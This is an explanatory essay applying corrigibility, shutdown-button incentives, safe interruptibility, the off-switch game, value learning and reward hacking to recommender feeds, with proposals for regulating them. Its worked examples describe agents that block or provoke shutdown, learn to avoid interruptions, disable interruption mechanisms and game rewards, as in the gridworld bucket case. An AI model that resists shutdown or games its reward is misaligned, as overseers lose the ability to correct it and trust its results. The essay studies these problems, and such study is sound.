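*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets four conditions for a corrigible agent. It must at least tolerate its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably help. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair safety measures that break, or at least tell the programmers about the breakage. It must preserve their ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

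Earlier research used a shutdown button to study a small version of the problem of getting an agent to accept correction. The aim was an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, neither prevents nor causes the press, builds only systems that also obey the button, and otherwise pursues its normal goal. Nayebi (2026) still uses a paraphrase of this list to define corrigibility.

Suppose an agent expects 10 units of utility if it keeps running and c units if the programmers press its shutdown button. The chance of a press is 50%, but the agent can give up 1 unit to block the button and guarantee that it keeps running. Doing nothing is worth 5 + 0.5c and blocking the button is worth 9, so the agent blocks it if c is below 8. If c is above 10, the agent does better when it shuts down, so it has a reason to provoke the programmers into pressing the button. Setting c to 10 removes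 the motive to block the button and the motive to provoke a press.

A general version of this fix sets the reward for shutting down equal to the reward the agent expects from running. Soares and colleagues found that it fails in two ways. The agent won't give up even a tiny amount of reward to ensure that software it writes also shuts down when the button is pressed. It also gains from arranging its own shutdown after bad luck. If a coin toss gives a reward of 10 on heads and nothing on tails, the agent builds an arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected reward from running is 10, and the agent also gets 10 for shutting down.

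Soares and colleagues did not think concerns about shutdown and correction applied to the software of their time, because programmers who found a bug could "simply stop the system and modify it arbitrarily". The problem begins when an agent has enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider disabling its shutdown button or talking people out of pressing it.

### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) addressed a narrower problem that can arise in much simpler systems. *Interruptibility* (Yudkowsky, 2017) summarized the requirement that an agent people interrupt "must not learn to avoid future interruptions."

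"Safely Interruptible Agents" gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, the operator has to shut the robot down and bring it in, so it earns nothing. The average reward for carrying drops to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors and neglect the more important job, even though the operator only meant to protect it from the rain.

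An algorithm is safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions during training, it eventually learns to act as well as it would if nobody were going to interrupt it again. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible, because it values each action on the assumption that the agent will make the best available choice next. SARSA is not, because it learns from the next action that actually occurs, even if the operator forced it. A small change makes SARSA safely interruptible: after an interruption, the update uses an action the agent would have chosen. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that adjust a policy directly could easily be made safely interruptible, and cited Ronald Williams's 1992 paper, which introduced one such method, REINFORCE.

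This result applies differently to the systems at YouTube and Facebook because they were trained with different methods. Facebook's notification model used a form of Q-learning, the long-horizon ranker that Ie and colleagues tested used SARSA, and YouTube's candidate generator used REINFORCE. The proofs for Q-learning and SARSA assume a finite set of situations that the agent can revisit indefinitely, so they don't establish that Facebook's neural network was safe to interrupt. They do show that the training method can affect whether a system is safe to interrupt, even if the system has no representation of a shutdown button.

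### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, tried to give a robot an incentive to leave its off switch alone. The robot is designed to maximize the human's utility but is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to let it proceed or switch it off.

Suppose the robot thinks its action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. The human knows which, and vetoes the action if it is bad. The robot's expected payoffs are

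act: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4
switch off: 0
defer: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

Deferring is worth 3 more than acting because the human's decision carries information the robot lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to both good and bad outcomes of the action.

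If the human never vetoes anything, deferring is worth 4, the same as acting. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth 7 − 10e, so a robot whose human errs more than 30% of the time does better to ignore the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should ignore it. A designer can strengthen the incentive to defer by making the robot less certain, but a robot that is less certain than the evidence warrants is also less useful.

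Later work has focused on the human's mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) studies a robot whose human operator may act irrationally. According to *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a robot facing a human of limited rationality will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain what the human wants.

### Engineers correcting the model

The YouTube model could only make recommendations, which gave it no access to the servers, the training code or the decision to launch a new version. Its engineers changed the production model several times during their published tests, and they ran it alongside three variants for five days to check one setting. In terms of the off-switch game, the model had no option to disable the switch or to ask permission.

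Google's engineers treated replacing a model as maintenance. *The ML Test Score*, by Breck, Cai and colleagues, lists 28 tests and monitoring needs for machine-learning systems in production, including one for how quickly and safely a team can return to an earlier version. This advice shows what Google staff considered good practice, but it doesn't prove that the YouTube team ran the test.

The model's recommendations could affect whether it stayed in use only through the viewing figures in an A/B test. Such a test runs far longer than the few hours of reward used in training, so training did not reward the model for surviving it. Versions that raised viewing did stay in use longer because the company preferred them, but it could have dropped any of them the next day.

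However, a model could still have some influence after it was removed. Chen and colleagues note that each production recommender supplies the training data for the next experiment. Without the off-policy weight, a new model tends to copy the old one's mistakes. The fourth condition for corrigibility concerns successors, and a recommender affects its successor through this data without building it or intending to affect it.

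Restoring an old version of the model has a similar limit. The old version was not trained on this week's videos. If engineers retrain it to include them, the new training data comes from sessions in which people watched what the newer model had recommended.

### What an interruption teaches

Engineers can also leave a model running and override some of its choices, which is closer to what happened to the warehouse robot. Suppose viewers of a 6-minute video about a celebrity trial usually go on to watch a 20-minute conspiracy video. With a discount factor of 0.9, the trial video gets credit for 6 + 0.9 × 20 = 24 minutes. An 8-minute cookery video, which people usually follow with 10 minutes of something similar, gets credit for 8 + 0.9 × 10 = 17 minutes, so the model learns to favour the trial video.

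Now an engineer blocks the conspiracy video, and viewers of the trial video leave when it ends. The trial video's credit drops to 6, and the model learns to favour the cookery video. Like the robot that stays indoors, the model has learned to avoid the path on which people intervene. The company might welcome that result if the conspiracy video deserved the block. But if the block was a mistake and the engineer lifts it the next day, the trial video stays at a disadvantage until new sessions restore its credit.

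The off-policy weight doesn't solve this, because it doesn't correct for the rest of the session, where the engineer intervened. The blocked video also gets no direct penalty, because the model learned only from recommendations that earned some reward. If someone uploads a copy under another title and people watch it, ordinary training will make the model more likely to recommend the copy, which from outside might look like the system evading its operators.

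### The viewer's off switch

The off-switch game describes a viewer's position better than an engineer's. Each thumbnail on the homepage is a proposal that the viewer can ignore, while autoplay is closer to acting because the next video starts unless the viewer stops it. But the viewer's veto is useful only if it depends on what is good for them. Under the numbers above, deferring to viewers' clicks is worse than acting without asking if misleading thumbnails and late-night tiredness make them choose wrongly more than 30% of the time.

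The robot in the game is also uncertain about what the human wants, and it treats a veto as evidence about that. YouTube's model had only its fixed reward, with no separate estimate of the viewer's preferences that a refusal could correct. Value learning aims to provide such an estimate.

A viewer can also interrupt the model by closing the app, and training in effect rewarded the model for preventing that. Suppose a 10-minute lecture answers a viewer's question and they close the app. The lecture gets credit for 10 minutes. A 5-minute clip that leads to two more of the same length gets 5 + 0.9 × 5 + 0.81 × 5, or about 13.6. Over many sessions, this trains the model to recommend videos after which people keep watching.

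Whether a feed resists correction when it keeps someone watching depends on how it does so. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe corrigibility as following a human overseer's instructions "without inappropriately influencing them". Recommending another good video is a fair way to keep someone watching and exploiting their worries about their health is not, but both can add the same number of minutes to watch time.

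Engineers could apply safe interruptibility by crediting the lecture with the viewing that would probably have followed if the person had stayed, so that the model gained nothing by preventing an exit. But people often leave because a video was bad, and a model that ignored all exits would lose that information. The warehouse robot doesn't have this problem because rain is unrelated to how well it carries boxes.

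The people surveyed for *Mysterious and Manipulative Black Boxes* (2023), a study of how the public sees recommender systems, wanted to be able to opt out of automated recommendations and use another way of ranking. Opting out gives a viewer control without changing the model's objective, but it corrects only that viewer's feed. The model then learns from the people who stay, and its performance metrics may improve because its most dissatisfied users are no longer counted.

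### Correcting the company

YouTube's and Facebook's engineers could replace a model, but they couldn't decide alone what counted as an improvement. At Facebook, that decision went as high as Zuckerberg. If the thing to be corrected is the company, with its metrics and its revenue, it resembles the agent that Soares and colleagues worried about. It can foresee a regulation and lobby against it, keep its research private, or put an off option where few people will find it. *AGI Alignment Should Solve Corporate Alignment*, a forum post, draws a related parallel, noting that companies already pursue their goals through employees and middle managers who only partly share those goals.

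The four conditions are easy to apply to a company that runs a feed, and applying them requires no theory of AI. The company must obey corrective orders, not mislead the regulator, report any safeguards that fail, and keep its safeguards working when it reorganizes or launches a new product.

Corrigibility introduced the aim of removing a system's motive to resist correction, but that aim doesn't carry over to a feed run by a company. The off-switch game removes the motive by giving the robot the same payoff as the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared their game to the principal-agent problem in economics, in which an employer designs incentives for an employee. They noted that an artificial agent has no inherent conflict of interest with the person it serves, whereas a company does.

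Suppose the action from before, worth +10 or −10 to users, is a ranking change that earns the company 5 either way. Launching it earns 5, while deferring to a regulator who vetoes the bad cases earns an average of 0.7 × 5 = 3.5. Making the company less certain about its users' interests changes neither figure. To make deferring more profitable, the regulator needs ordinary law enforcement, with an expected penalty of more than 1.5 for launching without permission.

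Soares and colleagues rejected penalties as a way to control an AI system, because the system would look for forms of deception that the penalty didn't cover. They compared it to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread. The objection applies to companies too, since they employ lawyers to find gaps in the rules. But it was written about smarter-than-human agents, and penalties have a better chance of working on companies, because courts can question employees and employees sometimes leak documents. Compensating a company for profits lost to a ban would bring back the problem of the coin and the arm, since the company would have a reason to get its failing products banned.

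Corrigibility therefore becomes ordinary corporate control when applied to a company. The off-switch game is still useful for thinking about the regulator, because it shows that a veto is only as good as the judgement behind it. In 2019 the companies had experimental evidence that regulators mostly lacked, so a company that sincerely wanted to serve its users could have argued that it knew better, and sometimes it would have been right.

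### A duty for 2019

Financial law already had a duty of this kind. *Resilience of Trading Systems*, a chapter of EU rules on algorithmic trading, requires an investment firm to have a "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client was responsible for each order. The duty has applied since 3 January 2018, according to Better Regulation's *Article 12 Kill functionality*.

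ESMA (2017), the EU's securities regulator, explained that the function matters particularly when an algorithm isn't behaving as expected. It did not read the rule as requiring a single button that controls everything. The same chapter requires firms to set out clear methods for developing and testing an algorithm before they deploy or substantially update it, according to the British regulator's handbook (FCA, *Resilience of Trading Systems*, 2017). All these duties fall on the firm, so nobody has to decide whether the algorithm is an agent.

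A regulator could have adapted this model for large feeds in 2019 with three requirements. The company would have to be able to restore an earlier version of its ranking within a fixed time, such as a day. It would have to give each user a setting that turns off personalized ranking until the user turns it back on. It would also have to log every staff override of the ranking, with the time, the reason and the name of the person who approved it.

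An inspector could have tested all three without understanding the neural network. For the first, the inspector would pick a past version and watch the engineers restore it for a small share of users. This would show whether the old model still ran on the current software and whether the company had a fallback for videos uploaded since. For the off option, the inspector could set up two accounts that follow the same channels, give them different viewing histories, and switch ranking off on both. The two feeds should then show the same items in the same order, including after an app update. The log is harder to verify, but the inspector could compare it with records of software changes and ask about any change missing from the log.

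A company could have passed this inspection without changing its objective. If Facebook had gone back in mid-2019 to its ranking from a month earlier, each interaction would still have been worth the same number of points. Restoring the formula from before January 2018 would have changed more, but by mid-2019 publishers and political parties had adapted their posts to the new formula. Users who switched ranking off would still have seen those posts.

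The inspector would probably also have missed a learned strategy like the one in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, where each recommendation looks unremarkable and only the sequence polarizes the user. *Unknowable Manipulators* (2017), which considers what strategies might emerge if reinforcement learning were used to run a social network's feed, had already warned that such manipulation is inherently hard to detect.

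The log would have recorded only overrides, so it would have had no entry for a fix to Facebook's formula that never launched because it failed Zuckerberg's condition about "meaningful social interactions." To find such a fix, an inspector would have needed a record of the fixes staff proposed and the reasons managers gave for rejecting them.

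## Applying value learning and side-effect concepts to a feed

Value learning changes what the ranking optimizes, unlike an order to restore last month's ranking or to let users switch personalization off. A recommender built this way would treat a click as evidence about what the person wants, rather than as the goal.

### A game with one informed player

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described value learning as a game between a human and a robot. Both players receive the same payoff,

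R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the human's and the robot's actions, and θ describes what the human wants. The human knows θ. The robot starts with only a probability for each possible θ and updates these by watching the human. Because they share the payoff, the robot gains by learning θ and the human gains by teaching it.

In an example from the paper, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.52, a human working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. But the robot initially considers every θ equally likely and assumes the human is doing what is best on this turn. If the human makes two paperclips, the robot infers a clear preference and makes 90 more, worth 46.8. If the human makes one of each,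 the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human therefore does better by giving up 0.04 on the first turn to teach the robot.

Some viewers try to teach a feed in the same way, by scrolling past a clip they would enjoy because they don't want twenty more like it. YouTube's REINFORCE model could learn little from this, because it learned only from recommendations that received some reward. Because that reward was fixed, its training also didn't test whether watching was what people wanted.

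Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning makes assumptions that fit a feed badly. It treats the human's reward parameters, θ, as fixed, whereas recommendations may change what people want, and it assumes that the human knows θ. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, relaxed the further assumption that the human acts rationally, but still assumed that the human knows the reward.

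### Two viewers with the same clicks

Suppose Nadia and Tom both watch short clips in bed from eleven until midnight. Nadia enjoys it and would choose to do it again. Tom wants to be asleep by eleven but can't stop once he has started. Each continues to the next clip with probability 0.9. By Bayes' rule, each new view multiplies the odds that a viewer is like Nadia by

P(view | enjoys it) / P(view | can't stop) = 0.9 / 0.9 = 1

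A system that starts at 50% therefore stays at 50%, however many clips it records. A system that assumes people act in their own best interests does worse, because it concludes that both viewers are enjoying themselves. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, and that earlier methods picked one by a rule of thumb.

Other evidence could distinguish the two. Suppose the app asks the next morning whether the hour was worth it, and 80% of people like Nadia say yes but only 30% of people like Tom do. After one "no", the probability that the viewer is like Nadia falls from 50% to 22%. After a second "no" on another morning, it falls to about 8%, if the two answers are independent. A time limit Tom set for himself would also be evidence. So would a stated goal of sleeping by eleven, although people often state goals they don't act on.

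*What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) suggests asking people for judgments over a longer period. A platform could show people a summary of their past month's recommendations and usage, give them time to reflect, and ask how well these matched their goals. Some technology companies have used versions of this, called "the regret test".

In the comments on Vendrov and Nixon's essay, Rohin Shah described several ways that training on such judgments could fail. A company can afford to collect only a limited number, so a model trained on them might give high scores to terrible posts unlike any in the sample. The sample might leave out people who just want mindless fun. People might also judge badly in retrospect, and remove so much "unvirtuous fun" that they stop using the product.

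### Estimating value at Twitter

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, tried to infer value from several kinds of behaviour at once. They treated value as a hidden yes-or-no variable V and estimated

P(V = 1 | everything the user did with the item)

To do this, they needed one behaviour whose meaning they could take as known, which they called the anchor. They chose Twitter's "See less often" button and assumed that nobody presses it on something they value. With a diagram of which behaviours depend on which others, they could then work out what the other behaviours implied about value. They fitted the model to three days of data from millions of users on push notifications that Twitter's software had selected.

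Starting from 50%, a click raised the estimated probability of value to 65%, watching a video raised it to 77%, and a reply raised it to 93%. These figures depend heavily on which links the diagram includes. In a version without links from clicking and opening to "See less often", a click lowered the probability to 32%. People often open a tweet to see what it is before they press "See less often", so leaving out those links made a click look like a sign of low value. The researchers also had to assume that notifications sent at random were worth nothing and that half of those chosen by the algorithm had value.

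The 93% for replies is surprising because Milli and colleagues warn that people reply to things that make them angry. The anchor may partly explain the figure. "See less often" picks up annoyance better than regret, and someone like Tom may never press it while he is watching. His viewing would then count as evidence of value. The researchers recommended checking the estimates against surveys, but they tested only whether the behaviours were related as they expected. They did not report whether the estimates improved anyone's notifications.

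### The missing measure

In a comment on Vendrov and Nixon's essay, an engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender objected that nobody had said how to measure alignment with users' interests. The engineer argued that people would certainly prefer Netflix's recommendations to random ones, so the system was already aligned in a basic sense. Without a way to measure alignment, the engineer could not tell whether any further change was progress. Another commenter had tried to turn off YouTube's recommendations because they led to more viewing than the commenter wanted, and doubted that every system met even this basic standard.

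A later comment in the exchange defended Netflix on the grounds that people say they want uplifting documentaries but watch reality crime shows. If recommending the documentaries made more people cancel, it would be unclear which preference was the true one. Netflix also earns money from subscriptions rather than viewing time, so its interests should match its customers' as long as people pay for what they want. A monthly payment is probably a more considered choice than a click at midnight, although people forget to cancel. Most users of Facebook and YouTube pay nothing, so those companies lack even this signal.

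The engineer was right that there was no agreed measure, but companies had made progress on particular problems without one. Stray and colleagues describe a common procedure, which they call "values engineering". A company notices a problem such as clickbait, has people label examples, trains a classifier on the labels, and adjusts the ranking. Spotify did something similar for a positive goal when it defined a playlist as fair if it included artists at different levels of popularity. But the procedure is slow, and it favours problems that designers and their friends happen to notice. It can also replace one problem with another, as when a company switches from optimizing for clicks to optimizing for time spent and gets less clickbait but more compulsive use.

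One participant in the forum discussion believed that most companies would adopt a well-validated measure of value to users even if it slowed short-term growth somewhat. One reason to doubt this is that Facebook weakened its demotion of posts that users considered bad for the world when the demotion reduced usage. Facebook was using its own measure, which was hardly well validated, so it might have treated a better one differently.

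### Whose values count

Even a perfect estimate of what each person wants would not determine what a feed should show. Suppose a platform knows that an unverified rumour about a local candidate is worth 3 to the reader and 2 to the person who posted it, but harms the candidate by 4. A dull report on the candidate's housing policy is worth 1 to the reader, 1 to its author and nothing to the candidate. If only the reader counts, the rumour scores higher, by 3 to 1. If all three people count equally, the report scores higher, by 2 to 1. If the candidate counts half as much as the others, the rumour scores higher again, by 3 to 2. More accurate estimates would not settle how much weight each person should get, and it isn't obvious that one person's 3 can be compared with another's.

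Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning avoids this problem by having only one human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a version in which the robot serves a group with competing objectives, but leave it for future work. The shared payoff also leaves out the company, as in the off-switch game. A company that earns money from advertising may know well what its users want and still choose a different objective.

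Conflicts can also arise within one person. In their 2022 synthesis, Stray and colleagues ask what a platform should do if someone requests dieting videos and it can infer that they have an eating disorder. If research shows that such videos harm people with the disorder, refusing might be reasonable, or even obligatory, but a system that learns only from stated wishes would show the videos.

Stray, Vendrov and colleagues describe an attempt to let the affected people choose the weights. Donors, recipients, volunteer drivers and staff of a food-delivery charity each helped build a model of their own preferences. A new system then matched donations with recipients by treating each model's ranking of the options as a vote. It combined the votes with a Borda count, which gives each option points according to its place in each ranking. The researchers reported that the new system distributed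 food better and that participants found it fairer. A charity can identify the groups it affects, but a platform with a billion users would first have to decide who gets a vote and whether to include non-users such as the candidate.

### Side effects and reward hacking

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes five practical research problems, mostly using the example of an office-cleaning robot. Two of them concern objectives that leave something out or measure the wrong thing. A negative side effect is damage to something the objective doesn't mention. For example, a robot rewarded only for moving a box will probably knock over a vase in its path. Reward hacking means scoring well in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can earn its reward by disabling its vision instead of cleaning.

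A ranker trained on watch time is not trained to account for its effects on users' sleep and opinions unless those effects change how long users watch. Whether a late night counts as a side effect or as reward hacking depends on what watch time was meant to measure. YouTube adopted it as a sign of value to the viewer. Nadia enjoys her hour, so her tiredness the next day is a side effect. Tom's hour is closer to reward hacking, because it counts in full even though he doesn't get that value from it.

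On a feed, people do much of the reward hacking, for example with misleading thumbnails. A myopic ranker doesn't need to discover such tricks, because it promotes whatever scores well on its metric. Amodei and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, that a metric stops being a good one when it becomes a target, which describes creators' behaviour well. They also describe an advertising system that shows popular adverts in larger type, which gets them more clicks and makes them look even more popular. A feed can create the same feedback loop by placing popular posts at the top.

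Several of the paper's remedies would work at least partly on a feed. One is to cap the reward. If only the first 60 minutes of a person's daily viewing counted, the system would gain nothing by keeping Tom up longer, though it could still fill the hour with clips he regrets. Another, which the paper discusses as "scalable oversight", is to combine rare, careful judgments with easily collected signals that help predict them. Platforms that trained models on survey answers were already doing a simple version of this, though the predictions were weak.

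A third remedy, penalizing the system's impact, is harder to apply. The designer has to compare the world under the system with the world under some passive alternative, and a feed has no obvious one. An empty screen is unrealistic, and a chronological feed isn't neutral, as the 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram showed. Also, unlike breaking a vase, changing people's opinions can be good for them. Amodei and colleagues say that there is no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. The penalty therefore has to distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones, which requires information about what people value.

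"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" said that systems that only make recommendations to human users have "relatively limited potential to cause harm". Its example was speech systems, whose output a person can easily check. A viewer can't check what a feed left out or how it has affected them over several months. Amodei and colleagues also thought that designers of the relatively simple systems of the time could correct bad objectives without too much harm. Facebook was slow to correct its 2018 ranking formula, which suggests that this was too optimistic.

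### Feeds that take instructions

Vendrov and Nixon proposed a recommender that would let people describe their long-term goals in ordinary language. Large language models have since made this practical. In December 2025, Instagram began showing American users the topics that its software had chosen for their video feed and letting them edit the list (Leech 2026, *How to train your algorithm*). Threads, another Meta app, let people post a request beginning "Dear Algo", which changed their feed for three days (Social Media Today, *Threads Expands Manual Algorithm Control Option*). By June 2026, people could make these requests privately and choose how long they lasted, from one day to one week (The Indian Express, *Fed up with your feed?*). Facebook added a chatbot prompt for the same purpose in October (Hutchinson 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*).

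Meta still decides which wishes count and how much. Bell (2026), in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*, found that users could not ask for more posts from accounts they follow. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Shape Your Feed*, describe a Meta system that removes posts matching something the user has asked not to see and scores the rest by

score = α · (match with the request) + (1 − α) · (predicted engagement)

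Suppose a user asks for more cooking. A cooking video has a match of 0.9 and a predicted engagement of 0.2, while a celebrity clip has 0.1 and 0.7. If α, the weight on match, is 0.3, the clip wins by 0.52 to 0.41. If α is 0.5, the cooking video wins by 0.55 to 0.40. The company sets α, so it decides how much the user's request counts. Xu and colleagues report that the system improved relevance and user sentiment in live tests, and that its matching component was 98.85% accurate offline. That figure measures how accurately the system judged posts against a request, not whether the request matched what the user would want on reflection.

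People also find it hard to say what they want. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, asked 400 people to describe an ideal feed of posts from the social network Bluesky. Some then did an interview with a language model, which covered the feed's purpose and cases they hadn't considered, such as how much sarcasm a humour feed should allow. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the resulting feed to the one from their first description, 29% preferred the first, and 23% were neutral. People who revised their descriptions without an interview were split almost evenly between their two feeds. The interview helped, but the results also count against the assumption that the human already knows θ, since many participants worked out what they wanted only when asked.

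Researchers have proposed ways to make such instructions easier to correct. *PILOT* (2025) keeps a user's preferences in a visible store, where they can pause or delete an entry or return to an earlier version. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) proposes a similar log with controls for strengthening or weakening each instruction, partly so that people can turn down content they watch out of habit. These controls would suit Tom if he used them, but Social Media Today expects that few people will, because few have used earlier controls, even those that users had demanded. Shah worried that people would use a language interface to find evidence of how terrible their political opponents are, and become more polarized.

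### Disclosing and testing the objective

A legislature in 2019 could have required large platforms to disclose what their recommenders optimized. The disclosure would have covered the predicted actions, the points for each, the reward horizon, and the metrics used to decide which test versions to launch. Facebook would have had to reveal how many likes a comment was worth, and YouTube how many hours of viewing its REINFORCE model counted. The launch metrics would have revealed goals that a company pursues only through A/B tests. Publishing exact weights would help spammers, so companies might have given those to the regulator in confidence.

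The law could also have required companies to test the objective against users' considered judgments. Every three months, a random sample of users would rate posts the feed had shown them a week earlier, mixed with posts it had ranked too low to show. The company would then publish how closely its scores matched the ratings. This would partly answer the Netflix engineer, because repeating the test would show whether the match was improving even if nobody agreed on how close a match was good enough. The regulator would have to write the questions, since a company could word them to its advantage. The sample would miss people who had quit in disgust and people harmed by what others read.

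A third duty would have required a company to test any new training method before adopting it, to see whether it rewarded the system for changing its users. A switch from predicting the next click to counting visits over the following week, for example, would have called for such a test. Regulators had little to draw on for this in 2019. Krueger and colleagues' paper on such tests dates from 2020, and passing a test on a toy problem is weak evidence about a production system. A trial on real users would have been more informative, if the company had to report changes in their interests as well as their engagement.

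None of these duties would have forced a company to choose a better objective. A platform could have disclosed that it optimized for comments, reported that users regretted a third of what they saw, and kept the same objective. To prevent that, the legislature would have had to set a minimum score, and so decide how much weight to give a viewer's considered judgment relative to the interests of creators, advertisers and people who never use the site.

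## What alignment researchers wrote about recommenders by 2020

By 2018 alignment researchers had developed ideas such as safe interruptibility and value learning, mostly by studying robots, video games and hypothetical machines. Recommender systems had a minor role in some of their main research agendas, while others used different examples. In 2019 and 2020 several people, including some in the field, argued for working directly on feeds.

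### The agendas of 2014 to 2018

MIRI's 2014 agenda used mathematical theory to study smarter-than-human machines. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues described MIRI's work as "at a more philosophical level" than their own and noted that it had not focused much on modern machine learning. MIRI's researchers didn't need a test system to work on proofs, so recommender feeds had no obvious place in the agenda.

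Recommenders were more likely to come up in the research agenda "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Amodei and colleagues thought that talk of superintelligence could make the discussion needlessly speculative, and they wanted problems that were "ready for experimentation today". They even used online advertising as an example of a feedback loop, but expected that a company with an obviously broken loop would lose only some revenue before replacing the system. They added that such faults often go unnoticed inside a larger system.

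"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" remarked, as part of an argument about autonomy, that systems which only output recommendations can do relatively little harm. A person can ignore bad advice, whereas a machine that controls an industrial process can do damage before anyone can correct it. One of the paper's remedies for reward hacking, "variable indifference", was closer to the later worry about feeds. It meant getting an agent to maximize its reward without also trying to manipulate human behaviour.

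None of the experiments proposed in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* used a recommender feed. To study side effects, the paper suggested having an agent move a block through a room full of vases. To study oversight, it suggested teaching a program to balance a pole on a cart when it sees its reward in only 10% of attempts, and then to play Atari games. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the original problems with real-world cases to find what the existing frameworks had failed to address.

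Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built nine small test environments to illustrate eight safety problems, none of which involves recommendation. In each environment, an agent moves around a grid of at most ten by ten cells and receives a visible reward, while a hidden "performance function" measures how well it does what the designers want. In one, the agent has to water tomatoes and is rewarded for every plant that looks watered. If it walks into a cell containing a bucket, the bucket covers its head and all the plants look watered. Both learning algorithms the team tried learned to exploit this. The reward differs from the performance function in the same way that watch time differs from value to the viewer.

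Another environment tested safe interruptibility. The direct route to the goal crosses a cell that freezes the agent half the time, and a longer route passes a button that disables the freezing. A2C, an algorithm that adjusts a policy directly as REINFORCE does, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, ignored the interruptions, as theory predicted, but only after a small change to the code. YouTube's REINFORCE model had no such button, so the result is little evidence of how it behaved, but researchers could have asked the same kind of question about a production training method.

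Leike and colleagues chose these problems with "very powerful artificial agents" in mind and regarded the safety of systems already in use as a separate, complementary subject. They left out learning a reward from people and overseeing a system with limited feedback, because both were harder to turn into a grid. Platforms were already working on those two problems with their surveys.

Leike's next agenda, published in 2018, took up the first of them. It was about reward modeling, in which one model learns from human feedback what people want and then supplies the reward for training another. The agenda gave music selection as a task with less room for damage. It also had a passage on misaligned objectives "currently in common usage in machine learning", in which Leike and colleagues gave as examples BLEU, a score for machine translation, and two measures of the quality of generated images.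 Clicks and watch time would have been better-known examples, and they affected many more people. The evidence that learned rewards could work came from gridworlds, Atari games and motor-control tasks, and the harder tasks the team imagined included writing a fantasy novel.

### The essay of May 2019

Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon published "Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area" on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. They used "aligned" mainly to mean that a recommender serves what people would want if they had more information and time to deliberate. An aligned recommender should also take less effort to supervise and be less likely to show people something traumatizing.

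Vendrov and Nixon mainly argued that work on aligning recommenders would carry over to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. They listed technical problems the two share. Recommenders are under constant attack, for example by intelligence agencies trying to influence elections and companies trying to push their websites up the rankings. No company could hire a team of testers with comparable resources, so keeping a recommender aligned under these attacks would teach researchers a lot about robustness. Recommenders also get feedback of varying quality from millions of users, while alignment researchers were testing their methods on gridworlds and simulated robots. Because recommenders are already in use, bad ideas would fail quickly and researchers could move on to others.

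Vendrov and Nixon also thought success could backfire. People who came to trust their feeds might trust more powerful systems too readily, even if the alignment methods stopped working at higher levels of capability. A company that learned to reduce users' anger could use the same ability to increase it. And a partly aligned feed might suppress justified anger, such as anger at the failure to plan for Hurricane Katrina.

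Vendrov and Nixon argued that companies had not already built aligned recommenders, though these would be valuable, because the research was still too hard and risky and whoever paid for it would share the benefits with competitors. They expected companies to invest heavily once somebody had shown that it worked, as Google did after outsiders made a breakthrough in image recognition. Their median estimate was that 10 to 30 people working for three to five years could bring that point three years closer. They gave about a 30% chance that this picture was wrong in a way that dramatically undermined their analysis.

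They then estimated the stakes in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), a unit in which one year of full health counts as 1.

| Quantity | Estimate | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time spent on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix | 100 million user-years a year | 2.4 billion hours a day |
| Well-being lost during that time | 1 million QALYs a year | Assumed 1% shortfall compared with aligned systems |
| People working full-time on aligning recommenders | Probably fewer than 100 | At least ten times fewer than the thousands working on recommenders |
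| Share of the AGI alignment problem that a solution would solve | 1–10% | Technical overlap |
| Resulting reduction in AI risk | 0.01–0.1% | The 1–10%, scaled down |

The last row depends on a figure from 80,000 Hours, which estimated that doubling the $10 million a year then spent on alignment would reduce AI risk by about 1%. Vendrov seems to have taken 1 to 10% of that 1%. This step is odd because the 1% is the effect of doubling spending, not of solving the problem. If aligned recommenders solved a tenth of the problem, the reduction in risk could be much larger than 0.1%.

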